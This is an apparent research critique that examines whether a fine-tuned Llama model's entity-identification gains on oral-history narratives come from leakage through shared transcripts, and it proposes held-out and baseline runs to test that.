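According to the repository's description, Aperstein and colleagues released the narratives by transcript, the predictions from every experiment and the training scripts. A reviewer could therefore learn a good deal before fine-tuning anything:

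1. Read the training script to see whether the model learned to predict the narratives or only the answers.
2. Count the test examples that share a transcript with training examples, and mark those whose answer appears by name in a training narrative from that transcript.
3. Compare the fine-tuned model's gain over untuned Llama on the marked and unmarked examples. Entities named in several narratives may be more famous and so easier, but GPT-4o's scores on the same two groups would help show how much.
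4. Measure copied wording. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, uses the share of a held-out document's five-word sequences that occur anywhere in training. It found 51 of 2,944 held-out documents with a share of at least 90%, even after duplicates had been removed.
5. Score the fine-tuned model on the narratives that seem to contain too few clues.

The last check can use 500 test narratives that GPT-4o has already rated. GPT-4o judged that a reader could identify the entity in 42.0% of them and that this was unlikely or impossible in 50.8%. Aperstein and colleagues note that the 42.0% is close to the fine-tuned model's alias score of 41.4% and suggest that the best systems are near the limit of what the clues allow. But the figures could match even if the model was right about different narratives from the ones GPT-4o rated as identifiable. If the model often names entities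 that GPT-4o rated as unlikely or impossible to identify, it may be using something other than the clues. The ratings aren't a firm limit, though, because GPT-4o saw the answer before giving them.

In one test example, the narrative is about a great-grandfather who left Lithuania in the early 1900s, and the answer is Solomon Goodman. GPT-4o answered "Lithuanian Jews". An 8-billion-parameter model would be very unlikely to work out the name from such general clues, so a correct answer from the fine-tuned model would suggest that it had learned the name from another narrative in the same transcript. A reviewer could look for other test examples whose answers are this hard to infer from the narrative.

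### The runs that would decide

A team could hold out transcripts as well as entities by keeping the existing entity split and also removing a random fifth of the transcripts from training. That would leave about 14,400 training examples. The test set would contain about 930 examples from removed transcripts and 3,700 from transcripts still in training. Because the transcripts are chosen at random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, and the same fine-tuned model can be tested on both. Repeating this for each fifth would hold out every transcript once. The paper reports that fine-tuning costs under $20, so all five runs should cost less than $100.

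*BioDivergence* (2026) uses a stricter method for biomedical articles, keeping each connected component on one side of the split. This method would probably fail here because entities like the Marine Corps would link most of the transcripts. Transcripts that stay in training can still mention Hawaii, so a second version of the run should instead replace the names of test entities in the training narratives.

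Of the transcripts, 517 are interviews with veterans and 156 concern Japanese Americans. A model can learn which kinds of places and events each collection tends to mention, then use pretraining knowledge to guess ones that weren't answers in the training set. Holding out one collection at a time would test this. Collections differ in difficulty, so the figure to compare is the gain over untuned Llama on the same collection.

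To test what the untuned model knows, a team could give untuned Llama a short description of each test entity and ask for its name. Sampling answers isn't enough, because Gekhman and colleagues found cases where a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The team should also check whether the model ranks the right name above other names of the same type. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another method, which is to give the model only the first token of the answer and test whether it can finish it, using first tokens from wrong answers of the same type as a control.

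**The team should run a baseline with no pretraining.** Guessing the most common training answer won't work here, so the baseline needs another source of names. It could predict the type of entity from the narrative, then choose the most frequent name of that type in the training narratives, excluding any that are training answers. A stronger version would find the most similar training narratives, which will often come from the same transcript, and take a name from those. The team should score the baseline on exact names, because the looser rules give "California" credit for "University of California, Berkeley".

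The team could compare the gain on well-known test entities with the gain on obscure ones. They could also test entities from after Llama's training cutoff. Llama can't recall those entities' names, so the tuned and untuned models would both have to choose from the same list of names with descriptions.

| Run | Result that would support the paper's claim | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
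| New transcripts | Similar accuracy on removed and remaining transcripts | Much lower accuracy on removed transcripts: the model relied on other narratives by the same speaker |
| Test names replaced in training narratives | Little change | A clear drop: the training text was supplying answers |
| New collections | A similar gain over untuned Llama | A small gain: the model learned habits of these archives |
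| Knowledge of each entity | Most new correct answers concern entities the untuned model knows | Many concern entities it shows no sign of knowing |
| Baseline with no pretraining | A score near zero | A score of 10% or more: the training text gives away many answers |
| Obscure entities | A gain wherever the untuned model knows the entity | A gain on entities it doesn't know, and only with shared transcripts |
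| New entities, chosen from a list | Fine-tuning still helps | No gain: the skill works only with familiar entities |

If the knowledge test showed that the untuned model already knew nearly all the entities that the fine-tuned one named, that would confirm elicitation but wouldn't show that fine-tuning taught the model to combine clues. Elicitation is compatible with the claim of Aperstein and her co-authors. In a sample of 200, they found that GPT-4o's accuracy without examples fell from 33.5% on whole narratives to 12.9% on single sentences. Making the same comparison with the fine-tuned Llama would show whether it also needs the whole narrative or can recognise the answer from one familiar detail.

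The run with new transcripts should come first. It takes few resources, and its result matters to any archive that would use the model on interviews with people who aren't in the training data.

### What the evidence supports now

A claim that fits the present evidence would read:

*Fine-tuning on 17,971 narratives raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 17.8% with five examples to 38.9% on entities that were never training answers. The test narratives came from the same pipeline and collections as the training narratives, and probably almost all from the same transcripts. The model may have known many of the entities from pretraining, and training narratives may have named some of them.*

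The claim of "genuine generalization" is justified if it means giving correct answers that fine-tuning never taught directly. It is still unknown whether the model would do as well with new speakers, other archives or new entities.
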